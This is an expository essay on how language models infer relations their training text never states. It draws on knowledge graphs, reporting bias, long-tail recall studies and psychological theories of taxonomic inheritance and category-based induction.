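# Inferring relations that training text does not state: the role of taxonomies, and what relational benchmarks show

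## What is a relation, and when has a model not seen it?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers make one by training a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, on a corpus, or collection of text. People then ask the model how things relate, such as whether a whale is a mammal, what a carburettor is part of, or which country a town is in. The corpus states some of the answers but leaves out others, often because writers found them too obvious to mention. The model has to infer the missing answers from what the corpus does contain.

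An old and influential view is that such inference requires structured knowledge of the world, above all a taxonomy, or hierarchy of categories, in which robins fall under birds and birds under animals. A rival view is that it requires only enough text.

### Training, weights and prompts

Before training, software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares that output with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network's numbers, its weights, so that the right token becomes more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the sum

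L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

This formula has no term for truth, categories or relations. If the weights come to encode that whales are mammals, it is because doing so improved the predictions.

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes the outcome of training as compression. World knowledge, grammar and commonsense associations are all stored in the same weights, where the model can use them quickly and combine them freely. However, the compression loses detail, and what is stored stays fixed once training ends and is hard to audit.

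Knowledge in the weights differs from knowledge in the prompt, the text that a user or a program supplies along with the question. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls the two "parametric" and "contextual", and notes that models often ignore the prompt when it conflicts with what they learned in training. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026) further separates what the user writes from what a search system retrieves and inserts. Both reach the model as input tokens, so "knowledge in the prompt" can cover both. Where the premises come from affects what a correct answer shows about inference. If the prompt contains "dogs are mammals" and "mammals have lungs", a correct answer about dogs' lungs is evidence that the model can combine two sentences it was given. If the model is given only the question, both premises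 have to come from the weights.

### Relations, triples and the graphs that hold them

A relation is a named link between two things. Researchers write an instance of it as a triple with the link in the middle, such as (robin, is-a, bird). The order matters, because (bird, is-a, robin) is false.

Hypernymy is the relation between a kind and a broader kind that includes it. "Bird" is a hypernym of "robin", and "robin" is a hyponym of "bird". The working test is whether speakers accept "a robin is a kind of bird". The everyday words "is a" also cover a second relation, between an individual and its kind. Rex, for example, is a collie but not a kind of collie. Some databases therefore store the two relations under separate names.

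The part-whole relation links a part, or meronym, to its whole, or holonym. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) divides it into components (a brim is part of a hat), substances (gin is part of a martini) and members (a ship is part of a fleet). Antonymy links opposites such as "wet" and "dry". It holds between words more than between concepts, since "rise" and "fall" are antonyms, as are "ascend" and "descend", but hardly anyone would call "descend" the opposite of "rise". It also supports only limited inference, because a rich person is not poor, but a person who is not rich is not necessarily poor.

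A taxonomy is a chain or hierarchy of is-a relations, such as "an oak is a tree", "a tree is a plant" and "a plant is an organism". A knowledge graph is broader and can include a taxonomy. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the definition remains contentious and use an inclusive one: a graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world, whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them. Each edge is a triple.

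Three such resources supply much of the material for research on relations:

- WordNet is a lexical database of English, begun at Princeton University in the 1980s, in which sets of synonyms hang together mainly by hypernymy and part-whole links.
- ConceptNet is a graph of everyday words and phrases; Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, report 36 core relations, among them UsedFor and CapableOf, and over 21 million edges.
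- Wikidata is a general knowledge graph that volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts, with more than 123 million entries in October 2026.

### How one triple implies another

A triple on its own implies very little. Deriving a new triple from it requires a rule, which usually depends on the logical properties of the relation. Most of these inferences rely on one or more of four properties.

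| Property | Rule | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | (x, r, y) and (y, r, z) give (x, r, z) | The spoon is in the drawer and the drawer is in the kitchen, so the spoon is in the kitchen. |
| Symmetry | (x, r, y) gives (y, r, x) | Ann is married to Ben, so Ben is married to Ann. |
| Inverse | (x, r, y) gives (y, s, x), where s is r read backwards | Ann is Carl's parent, so Carl is Ann's child. |
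| Inheritance | (x, is-a, c), and every c has property v, so x has v | Every phone of this model takes the same charger, and yours is this model, so yours takes it too. |

Hypernymy is transitive, and hyponymy is its inverse. Synonymy and antonymy are symmetric, as are five more of ConceptNet's core relations. Inheritance is a property of the is-a link combined with another relation. *Classes and Properties*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, defines it as when a value specified for a class passes to its members.

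It is less clear whether the part-whole relation (meronymy) is transitive. Hogan and colleagues use "part of" as their example of a transitive relation, whereas Miller calls hypernymy transitive but meronymy "complex". Miller's caution fits ordinary speech. A handle is part of a door and a door is part of a house, but "the house has a handle" sounds wrong.

Rules can also join two different relations. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) separates "atomic" facts, which are single triples, from "inferred" facts, which are chains of triples. The chain (h, r₁, i) followed by (i, r₂, t) connects h to t through i. A question that needs two such steps is a two-hop question, and the unnamed middle term i is its bridge entity. In an example from *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2024), Alice works at XYZ Corp, the bridge entity, and XYZ Corp is located in New York, so Alice works in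 New York. This deduction depends on a rule that fails for anyone who works remotely.

### Four cases and one dog

Suppose a corpus mentions the Lundehund, a rare Norwegian dog, in only one sentence: "The Lundehund is a breed of dog from Norway." The rest of the corpus covers mammals, dogs and more common breeds in the usual way. Four true triples about the Lundehund then relate to the corpus in quite different ways.

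**Stated: (Lundehund, is-a, dog).** The sentence gives this outright. A model that answers correctly has recalled something, and no inference is needed.

The triple (Lundehund, has, lungs) is **implied**. The corpus states elsewhere that dogs are mammals and that mammals have lungs, so the Lundehund is a mammal by transitivity and has lungs by inheritance. Logicians call this entailment. As Hogan and colleagues define it, one set of statements entails another if every interpretation that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A mechanical procedure can approximate this by applying the rules to the stated triples, adding the conclusions to them, and repeating until nothing new appears. Every triple added this way is implied, though a limited set of rules can miss some entailments.

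Text can make a relation likely without implying it, as with (Lundehund, has, pricked ears). Suppose the corpus says that two other Norwegian breeds, the elkhound and the buhund, have pricked ears. It is a sensible guess that the Lundehund does too, but this does not follow, because no stated rule covers all Norwegian dogs. Psychologists call this kind of guess property induction, which means extending a property from one thing to others, more strongly the closer they are in the taxonomy.

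The triple (Lundehund, has, six toes on each foot) is **neither stated nor implied** in the imagined corpus. The trait is unusual among dogs, so a model that reasons from other breeds will answer with too few toes. A correct answer would be luck, or a sign that the corpus contained more than its owner thought.

Only the lungs and the ears require inference. That a Lundehund has lungs can be deduced, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are true and the rule is sound. Inferring the shape of its ears takes induction, which can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A tester should separate the two because errors in deduction are more serious. A model that denies that a Lundehund has lungs contradicts what its corpus implies, while one that expects floppy ears may have made a reasonable guess that was wrong.

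An unseen relation is a true triple that the training text never states, though the text may imply it. The facts about a Lundehund's lungs, ears and toes are all unseen in this sense, whether or not anyone could infer them. The definition relies on the open-world assumption, under which a triple that is neither in the data nor derivable from it is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, that triple would count as false. Ordinary text has to be read under the open-world assumption, because a corpus can leave out the sentence "Lundehunds have lungs" even though they have them.

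For real models and real breeds, it is hard to establish that a relation is unseen, because someone may have written the sentence about the lungs on the web. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by inventing the vocabulary. They took a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, based on the real world, and replaced its nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense words, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They then fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 short documents about this world. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, which puts the new facts into its weights. For some categories, which almost exactly match the Lundehund example, the documents stated only the parent category, and the test asked for everything that followed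 from it.

These held-out categories were very hard for the model. Putting the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them helped a lot with other deductions but barely helped with these. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to current systems, but the test design is still useful.

For the wrong answers, Lampinen and colleagues chose properties that truly belonged to other categories in the same dataset. They wanted to rule out success by co-occurrence, the appearance of two words near each other in text. "Lundehund" appears near "dog", and "dog" appears near "lungs", so a network might connect "Lundehund" to "lungs" through those associations without using a rule. The researchers suspect something similar in a simpler test of theirs, where training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may make "All X include Z" more probable by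 association alone. A right answer about an implied triple could therefore come from inference or from association.

### Explicit structure and learned structure

The claim that inference "requires structured knowledge" has two meanings, and people who argue about it do not always have the same one in mind.

Explicit structure consists of categories and relations stored as symbols that a person or program can read and edit. In WordNet, for example, an editor can move a species to another category by changing a link. Learned structure consists of categories and relations that nobody entered by hand and that appear as patterns in a network's internal activity. If the activity for "robin" and "sparrow" systematically resembles that for "bird", and the resemblance affects the network's answers, the network has something like a taxonomy even though it contains no list of categories.

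In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish explicit from implicit knowledge. They call knowledge explicit when it is stored in a medium separable from the system that produced it, where others can read, cite and revise it directly, and implicit when it exists only in a model's parameters or activations. Their explicit knowledge is broader than explicit structure because it includes plain documents. Their implicit knowledge is also broader than learned structure, because a network could store a million separate associations about animals with no hierarchy among them.

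The source of knowledge does not determine whether it is implicit or explicit. A model fine-tuned on every link in WordNet still holds that knowledge implicitly, because no editor can open the weights and correct one entry. Gao and colleagues say the same of any knowledge encoded in a model's parameters, even if it was derived from readable material. Triples pasted into a prompt remain explicit, although the model processes them in its activations.

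Gao and colleagues want AI systems built around an explicit layer of knowledge. Most of their reasons concern maintenance. People can inspect explicit knowledge, correct it, trace it to a source, test it against new data and pass it on to the next system. Only one of the advantages they list, that explicit units can be joined into longer chains of reasoning, bears directly on inference. It supports the claim that such a layer is useful, but does not show that a network without one cannot infer.

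The two readings also call for different evidence. Suppose a network trained only on text reliably infers that Lundehunds have lungs, in conditions that rule out recall and co-occurrence. That would be a counterexample to the claim that such inference requires explicit structure, but not to the claim that it requires learned structure. Testing the second claim would mean looking for the taxonomy inside the network.

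## Why can training text not state every relation a model needs?

The view that inference requires structured knowledge rests on an argument about what text leaves out. It has five steps:

1. True relations far outnumber the ones that text states.
2. People ask a useful model questions that depend on the unstated ones.
3. The stated relations alone do not settle the answers.
4. Something else must therefore favour some answers over others.
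5. That something is structured knowledge of the world, above all a taxonomy.

The first four steps hold, with exceptions. The fifth claims more than the other four can support, at least if "structured" means explicit.

### How much goes unstated

With N entities and R relations, there are N × R × N possible triples. Freebase, a large collaborative knowledge graph that has since closed, had over 40 million entities and 35,000 relations. Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015) calculate in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* that this allows more than 10¹⁹ triples, of which Freebase contained 637 million. The gap overstates how many facts Freebase lacked, because nearly all the possible triples are false. For example, most actors did not appear in most films, and relations such as marriage do not apply to films.

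The first step needs a count of triples that are true but missing. Freebase provides one. Its rules required a birthplace for every person, but 71% of the people in it had none listed.

Researchers can count unstated relations more fully in a smaller domain. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, asked people to list the features of 786 everyday things. The researchers kept about 8,200 of the features, which makes some 6.4 million possible pairs of a thing and a feature. People had listed about 20 features per thing. Two language models then judged the remaining pairs, which raised the total to about 700 per thing. The total rose because people leave out features that they would accept if asked. For example, most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans and for little else, but when asked, they agree that it also holds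 for a duck, a beer bottle and a cello.

On these figures, people listed about one true feature in 35. The 700 is probably too high, because the first model accepted 534,010 pairs, or nearly 700 per thing, before the second model rechecked them and could reject any. But even 200 would be ten times what people listed. A bigger problem is that a list typed in a few minutes is only a stand-in for text, and the web contains far more than 20 facts about dogs.

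### Three reasons for the gap

**Writers leave out the obvious.** *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) introduced the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it. In phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, "my head", "her head" and similar phrases appeared 18.9 million times, while the same phrases with "gallbladder" appeared 17,419 times. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time".

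Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias partly to a principle of the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, and the rest to a preference for interesting topics. When one fact normally implies another, writers tend to state the first and omit the second. For example, they call someone a Canadian citizen without adding that the person was born in Canada, but they do write "an Egyptian-born Canadian". Many of the gaps in text therefore fall where a reader could infer the missing fact.

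Text can leave out is-a links too. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, point out that a model easily learns to connect Barack Obama with "U.S. President" but may not learn that he is human, because hardly anyone writes it down. Colours are another example. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours that text gives to objects with those that people report. On most measures, text matched people's reports less closely for objects with one standard colour than for objects that come in several.

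Even so, a learner can find evidence in text for facts that no sentence states. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs. "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only because trees usually have them.

A few entities receive most of the mentions in training text, and the rest, which researchers call the long tail, are rarely mentioned. In *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge to its training text, 99.7% of Wikipedia's entities fall outside the most heavily linked group.

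Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how language models' accuracy on trivia questions varied with the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as that number went from ten to ten thousand. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted the relevant ones for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. It did much worse on questions that had previously had many relevant documents.

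Frequency still matters, but for some recent models the main problem is now recalling facts rather than storing them. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Among 16 open models of known size, model size and the amount of scholarship on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts by this test, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third when asked plain questions with no room to reason first.

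Recall failed more often for facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of these facts, close to the 99.5% for popular pages, but it could recall only 63.3% of those it had stored, against 84.6% for popular pages.

These studies all concern facts that somebody stated, so they bear only indirectly on the first step. An obscure village has a location, a climate, a history and neighbours just as Paris does, but if only three documents mention it, those documents omit most of these relations. The model then has few premises to reason from, and it recalls even those less reliably.

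**New things keep appearing.** Training text that ends in June has no sentence about a drug that regulators approve in July. *Open-World Knowledge Graph Completion* (2017) addressed the same problem in knowledge graphs, where earlier methods could only add links between entities already in the graph. When an entity is new, the model depends on the information in the question. If the user calls the drug a beta blocker, most of what the model can infer about the drug comes from that category.

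### Would more text, or a search engine, close the gap?

Training text probably omits few encyclopedic facts, as the 95–98% storage figure suggests. Training corpora are enormous, include encyclopedias, and may well include WordNet itself. Gordon and Van Durme concede that WordNet can tell a reader whether people have spleens, but they worry about subtler knowledge, which editors are less likely to think of listing.

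Adding more text of the same kind supplies few of the missing relations. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by how much supporting text each of five corpora contained, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Different collections cover much the same things because similar people wrote them for similar readers.

Image captions rarely state spatial relations. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a web-scale collection, actually describe where one object is in relation to another. Someone who photographs a cat beside a dog, for example, writes "a cat and a dog". Larger models and larger collections did not produce good spatial reasoning, but captions from annotators told to include such details did help. The models whose training data they examined date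 from 2024 or earlier, and captions are terser than prose, so the result does not carry over directly to current language models. It does show that a corpus can grow very large while people keep leaving out the same kinds of detail.

If a training corpus contains WordNet, it is also harder to test whether a model can infer WordNet's hierarchy, because the model may have read it during training.

Search at run time better addresses two of the three causes. A model with a search engine can look up a drug introduced last month or an obscure village, if someone has written about it. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieving documents made accuracy depend much less on the training corpus, though rare facts remained somewhat harder because the retrieval system also did worse on them.

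Search does little to supply the obvious facts, because nobody has written a page that states them. A query about the Lundehund's lungs may return one page that describes it as a Norwegian dog and another about the lungs of mammals. The model then has the premises in its prompt but still has to combine them. In the nonsense-word experiment, having the documents in the prompt barely helped with this kind of question.

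### Do people ask about what nobody wrote?

Little research tests the second step directly. A simple objection to this step is that people rarely ask about facts that are too obvious to write down, such as the fact that a Lundehund has lungs.

People ask questions whose answers depend on relations that text hardly ever states. An owner might ask whether smoke from a wood stove could harm the dog, and a sound answer relies on the fact that dogs have lungs without mentioning it. Gordon and Van Durme list other examples, such as that solid objects tend to keep their shape and that nobody can grab what is out of reach. Advice on getting a wardrobe up a staircase uses both. A model needs unstated relations mostly as premises, so a test that asks about them directly measures knowledge that users often need but seldom ask for.

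Users also ask about their own dogs, tenancy agreements and rashes, which no corpus describes. The model has to apply its general knowledge to the details given in the question.

### Why the stated facts leave the answer open

A possible world, as Nickel and colleagues use the term, assigns true or false to every possible triple. The stated triples rule out the worlds that contradict them. If k triples remain unstated, 2ᵏ worlds are left, so ten unstated triples leave 1,024 worlds and a hundred leave about 10³⁰. All of these worlds agree with the text, and any given unstated triple, such as the one about the Lundehund's lungs, is false in half of them.

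Rules such as transitivity and inheritance reduce this number because they let a learner discard every world in which the Lundehund has no lungs. The third step therefore needs a qualification for implied triples. The stated facts determine the answer once the rules are added, but the rules are not among the triples.

Where no rule settles the matter, there is a mathematical limit on what any learner can do. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, derive it from earlier work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala on why models produce falsehoods. Let D be the training data, U the set of statements absent from it, and T the set of true statements. A model f gives each statement s a probability f(s) of being generated. The probability that it generates an unseen truth is, on average,

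E[f(T ∩ U) | D] = Σ f(s) · P(s ∈ T | D), summed over all s in U,

and this cannot exceed the largest value of P(s ∈ T | D) for any single unseen statement. Now suppose that the data make every unseen statement equally likely to be true, and that only one in a million is. The largest value is then one in a million, and so is the ceiling for the model, whatever its size or training method.

A learner can therefore infer more than its text states only if the text makes some unseen statements more likely to be true than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues call these more likely statements the frontier and suppose that each has a probability between α and β of being true. The expected ratio of truths to falsehoods that a model generates from the frontier then lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model should produce one falsehood for each new truth,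 and at 90% it should produce one for every nine. Inferring the shape of a Lundehund's ears from those of other Norwegian breeds is a guess of this kind, and a model that makes many such guesses will get some wrong however well it reasons.

Some facts lie outside the frontier. Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules, from arbitrary ones, which a learner has to observe. For example, it is a systematic fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, but an arbitrary one that *The Shining* came out in 1977. The Lundehund's six toes are also arbitrary for someone who knows only about other dogs. No taxonomy supplies arbitrary facts, so the model needs the text or a search engine for them, and the fourth step does not apply.

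### The leap to explicit structure

The remaining cases require a way to rank the possible answers, and a taxonomy is a natural candidate but not the only one. In *Philosophers are Mortal*, Angeli and Manning (2013) built a system that judged unseen facts by their similarity to stated ones. Their database, extracted from the web, might lack the fact that philosophers are mortal but contain the fact that Greeks are. If philosophers resembled Greeks closely enough, the system would accept the missing fact as plausible. It measured resemblance by distance in WordNet and by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which words appear.

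The task was to distinguish held-out true facts from false ones made by swapping a term. The full system was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple version that used only word vectors reached 70.6%. The difference of 3.6 points can't all be attributed to WordNet, because the full system also averaged over more facts and combined eleven measures. Most of the gain over guessing came from patterns in text, without a hand-made hierarchy.

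This step does not follow from the first four, which establish only that a model needs some way to prefer certain unstated relations to others. The preference need not come from categories stored as symbols. Learned structure would also work, and for some questions a rough sense of which words are similar might be enough. Explicit structure is also subject to reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme repeat Douglas Lenat's story that Cyc, the hand-built knowledge base whose development he led, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it contained from that period were famous.

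Evidence that models can overcome reporting bias supports the same conclusion, though early results were mixed. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on how often people do various things. The models gave better estimates than raw word counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating. But they overestimated the frequency of rare and dramatic events, such as dying, so much that their estimates were less accurate overall than the word counts. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) asked larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone.

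Before using models to judge millions of pairs of things and features, Suresh and colleagues compared them with people on 6,122 pairs where every human judge had agreed. The researchers matched things and features at random, so few of these can have been pairs that anyone had volunteered. With GPT-4o rechecking the positive answers, the models separated true pairs from false ones very well, scoring above 3 on a scale where 0 is guessing. Some of those features surely appear in the training text, so not every correct answer was an inference. But the models do not consult a separate taxonomy when they answer, and facts such as a cello having a long neck are unlikely to appear in text often enough to explain the score.

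Current models also produce results that their training text cannot have contained. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's Claude, that refutes two long-standing hypotheses about how fast a computer can solve certain basic problems. The question is therefore how models generalise.

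## How does a taxonomy support inferences about facts nobody has stated?

Once a taxonomy states that the Lundehund is a dog, we can infer many facts that nobody has stated about it, such as that it has lungs, and guess at others, such as the shape of its ears. Most of the theory about both uses comes from psychologists trying to explain human reasoning, and they still disagree about how much of that reasoning depends on the hierarchy.

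### Storing a property once

In the 1960s the computer scientist Ross Quillian wanted to build a computer memory that could answer questions nobody had foreseen when entering the data. An earlier project had stored text word for word and indexed every word. Quillian noted in *Semantic Memory* (1966) that this memory could find statements that might bear on a question but could not, in general, infer an answer from them. He instead joined the meanings of words in a network of labelled links, which a person entered by hand, partly from a dictionary and partly from common knowledge. To compare two words, a program followed the links outward from both until the paths met, then described the connection in English.

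The psychologist Allan Collins thought people might store knowledge in a similar way, and in 1969 Collins and Quillian published a simpler, strictly hierarchical version. In their model, is-a links run from "canary" to "bird" and from "bird" to "animal". Other links attach each property to the highest category where it holds, so "is yellow" belongs to the canary, "has wings" to the bird and "can breathe" to the animal. Collins and Quillian called this principle cognitive economy.

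To check whether a canary can breathe, a search first looks for that property at "canary". If the property isn't there, the search moves up one is-a link and looks again, repeating this until it finds a match. This also works for a kind the learner has only just met. Baylor University's *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a teaching text, uses the invented example of an "oxynotel". Someone who knows only that an oxynotel is a bird can move up one link and infer that it flies.

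In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) use invented words to describe a balanced binary tree to language models. The tree has eight entities at the bottom and seven categories above them: four pairs, two groups of four, and one group of all eight. Each category has two properties of its own, so every entity has six, two from each of the three categories above it. Given the tree, the 14 category properties therefore imply 48 facts about individual entities.

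| | Flat list | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Storing everything about the eight entities | 48 facts | 14 properties and 14 links |
| Adding an entity to one of the pairs | 6 facts | 1 link |
| Adding a property to a group of four | 4 facts | 1 property |

A tree of this shape with N entities and k properties per category needs (k + 2)(N − 1) entries, while the flat list needs k × N × log₂N. For 1,024 entities with two properties per category, that is 4,092 entries for the tree and 20,480 for the list. But with four entities and one property per category, the tree needs nine entries and the list needs eight, because the links add more entries than inheritance removes.

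The second row of the table matters more for inference. Someone could have stated all 48 facts about the original entities, in which case the tree only stores them more compactly. But adding a new entity with a single link yields six facts about it that nobody has stated. If that link puts the entity in the wrong half of the tree, only the two properties at the top are sure to be right, and the other four are wrong.

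### Do people look things up this way?

If people answer questions by moving up a hierarchy, each extra level should add time. Collins and Quillian timed people as they judged whether sentences such as "a canary is yellow", "a canary has wings" and "a canary can breathe" were true. According to Baylor University, each additional level added about 75 milliseconds, for both properties and category membership.

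Later experiments produced timings that the hierarchy could not explain, and Langston gives several examples in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*. People confirm that a horse is an animal faster than that it is a mammal, although "mammal" should be closer. They also confirm that a robin is a bird faster than that a chicken is, although both are one link away. Psychologists call this a typicality effect, because robins are more typical birds. If a long search preceded every "no", people would be slow to reject false sentences about very different things, but they often reject these very quickly and hesitate over "a whale is a fish".

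In 1974 the psychologists Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips proposed an explanation without a hierarchy, in which people store each concept as a set of features and begin with a quick overall comparison. People answer "yes" quickly if the match is very good and "no" quickly if it is very poor. They need a slower check of the defining features only for cases in between, such as whether a whale is a fish. This accounts for all the awkward timings, but nobody has managed to list the defining features of a bird. Collins and Elizabeth Loftus replied in 1975 with a network whose links vary in length. It fits many of the findings, though Langston objects that such a flexible model predicts less.

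Familiar words are a poor test of inference, because people may have memorised that whales are mammals. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic therefore taught students new hierarchies. In one experiment the students learned nested categories of artificial bugs, and in another they studied a diagram of nonsense names until they could redraw it. The students were expected to take longer on sentences that spanned more levels, but in both experiments they were fastest on the sentences that spanned the most. With the diagram, they may have remembered which names were on the left and which were on the right.

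Confirming inferred sentences took longer only when 22 students memorised 16 separate sentences, such as "All HOBNIKs are FACNERs", without seeing the whole hierarchy. They took 3.3 seconds to confirm a sentence they had learned, 5.3 seconds for one that required a single inference and 6.9 seconds for one that required two. Accuracy fell from 87% for learned sentences to just under 70% for inferred ones.

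Murphy and colleagues conclude that reasoning up a hierarchy is a slow fallback, which people use when they have no quicker route. That weakens Collins and Quillian's account of everyday memory, but people need such a fallback for relations they have not seen stated. For example, Murphy and colleagues have seen hundreds of squirrels but cannot recall noticing whether any of them breathed. They attribute their confidence that squirrels breathe to knowing that squirrels are mammals and that mammals breathe air.

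### Guessing from a few examples

Inheritance requires a property that holds throughout a category. Often a learner knows only that one or two members have it. Osherson, Smith and colleagues studied such cases in *Category-Based Induction* (1990). They asked about properties on which most people have no opinion, such as having sesamoid bones, so that judgments would depend on the animals. Several patterns emerged:

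| Stronger argument | Weaker argument | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Robins and bluejays have it, so sparrows do | Robins and bluejays have it, so geese do | Similarity |
| Robins have it, so all birds do | Penguins have it, so all birds do | Typicality |
| Hippos and hamsters have it, so all mammals do | Hippos and rhinos have it, so all mammals do | Diversity |
| Robins have it, so all birds do | Robins have it, so ostriches do | Inclusion fallacy |

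The last pattern is a mistake. If all birds have a property, then ostriches have it, so the conclusion about ostriches cannot be less likely than the conclusion about all birds.

The researchers also collected ratings of 36 arguments from premises about two mammals to a conclusion about horses, and 45 arguments from premises about three mammals to a conclusion about all mammals. Other researchers have since tested their own models on these ratings.

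*A Relevance Theory of Induction* counts the resulting similarity-coverage model among the most influential accounts of induction. It scores an argument as

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Similarity compares the conclusion with whichever premise is most like it. Coverage takes the smallest category that includes everything mentioned, compares each member with the premise most like it, and averages the results.

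In the eight-entity tree, coverage is higher when the entities known to have a property are more diverse. Let the similarity of two entities be the share of their six properties that they have in common. It is 1 within a pair, 2/3 between pairs in the same group of four, and 1/3 across the two halves. If one entity has a new property, its coverage of all eight is (2 × 1 + 2 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3) / 8, or 0.58. Learning that its partner also has the property leaves coverage at 0.58, while learning the same about an entity in the other half raises it to 0.83. The inclusion fallacy arises in a similar way, because an entity's average similarity to all eight is 0.58, but its similarity to an entity in the other half is only 0.33.

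### The tree as a prior

The similarity-coverage model describes people's judgments without explaining why anyone should reason that way. Kemp and Tenenbaum supply a reason in *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning* (2009), which treats induction as a calculation of probabilities. The reasoner considers every set of animals that might have the property and gives each set a prior probability, its probability before any evidence. The reasoner then rules out the sets that contradict the premises. The probability of the conclusion is the share of the remaining probability on sets that make it true.

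A tree makes some sets of the eight entities more probable than others, so one example can provide information about the other seven entities. If all 256 possible sets were equally probable, one example would provide no such information, just as stated triples alone do not determine whether unstated ones are true.

A simple way to obtain such a prior is to imagine the property mutating as it passes down the tree. It starts at the top, present or absent with equal probability, and switches state at random at a rate λ per unit of branch. Two entities agree if the path between them contains an even number of switches. For a path of length d, the probability of that is

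P(agree) = (1 + e^(−2λd)) / 2.

Suppose each branch has length 1 and the mutation rate λ is 0.2. The two members of a pair are then 2 apart and agree on the property with probability 0.72. That probability falls to 0.60 at distance 4 and 0.55 at distance 6, barely above the 0.50 expected by chance. A higher mutation rate makes the property less predictable even between close relatives.

The same prior produces the diversity effect, in which dissimilar examples support a generalization more strongly than similar ones, with no separate term for coverage. When one entity is known to have the property, the probability that all eight have it is 9%. This rises to 12% if the entity's partner is also known to have the property, and to 16% if the second example comes from the other half of the tree instead, because two distant entities are unlikely to share a property unless it is widespread.

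Kemp and Tenenbaum's model of taxonomic reasoning uses diffusion instead of mutation. A continuous quantity varies gradually over the tree, and an entity has the property if the quantity exceeds a threshold at its position. The probabilities differ from those of the mutation process, but nearby entities still tend to both have the property or both lack it.

### Could features do the work alone?

Steven Sloman's *Feature-Based Induction* (1993) explains many of the same judgments without using categories. For an argument with one premise and features that are either present or absent, strength is the number of features the two animals share divided by the number the conclusion animal has. On the eight-entity tree, this gives 6/6 within a pair, 4/6 within a group of four and 2/6 across the halves. Distance in the tree gives the same order, so a tree model's correct predictions of such judgments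 cannot show that people use a tree.

In Sloman's model, extra premises strengthen an argument when they add features that the conclusion animal has and the earlier premises lack. The similarity-coverage model predicts that foxes and rhinos support a conclusion about weasels better than foxes and deer do, because they cover the mammals better. Sloman's model predicts the reverse, because rhinos share few features with weasels. Sloman found that people preferred the argument from foxes and deer.

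Sloman also found that people judged the argument "all animals have it, so all mammals do" to be stronger than "all animals have it, so all reptiles do". This finding is harder to reconcile with inheritance, because both conclusions follow with certainty from the premise and the is-a links. People who know that reptiles are animals evidently do not always apply that knowledge as a rule of inference.

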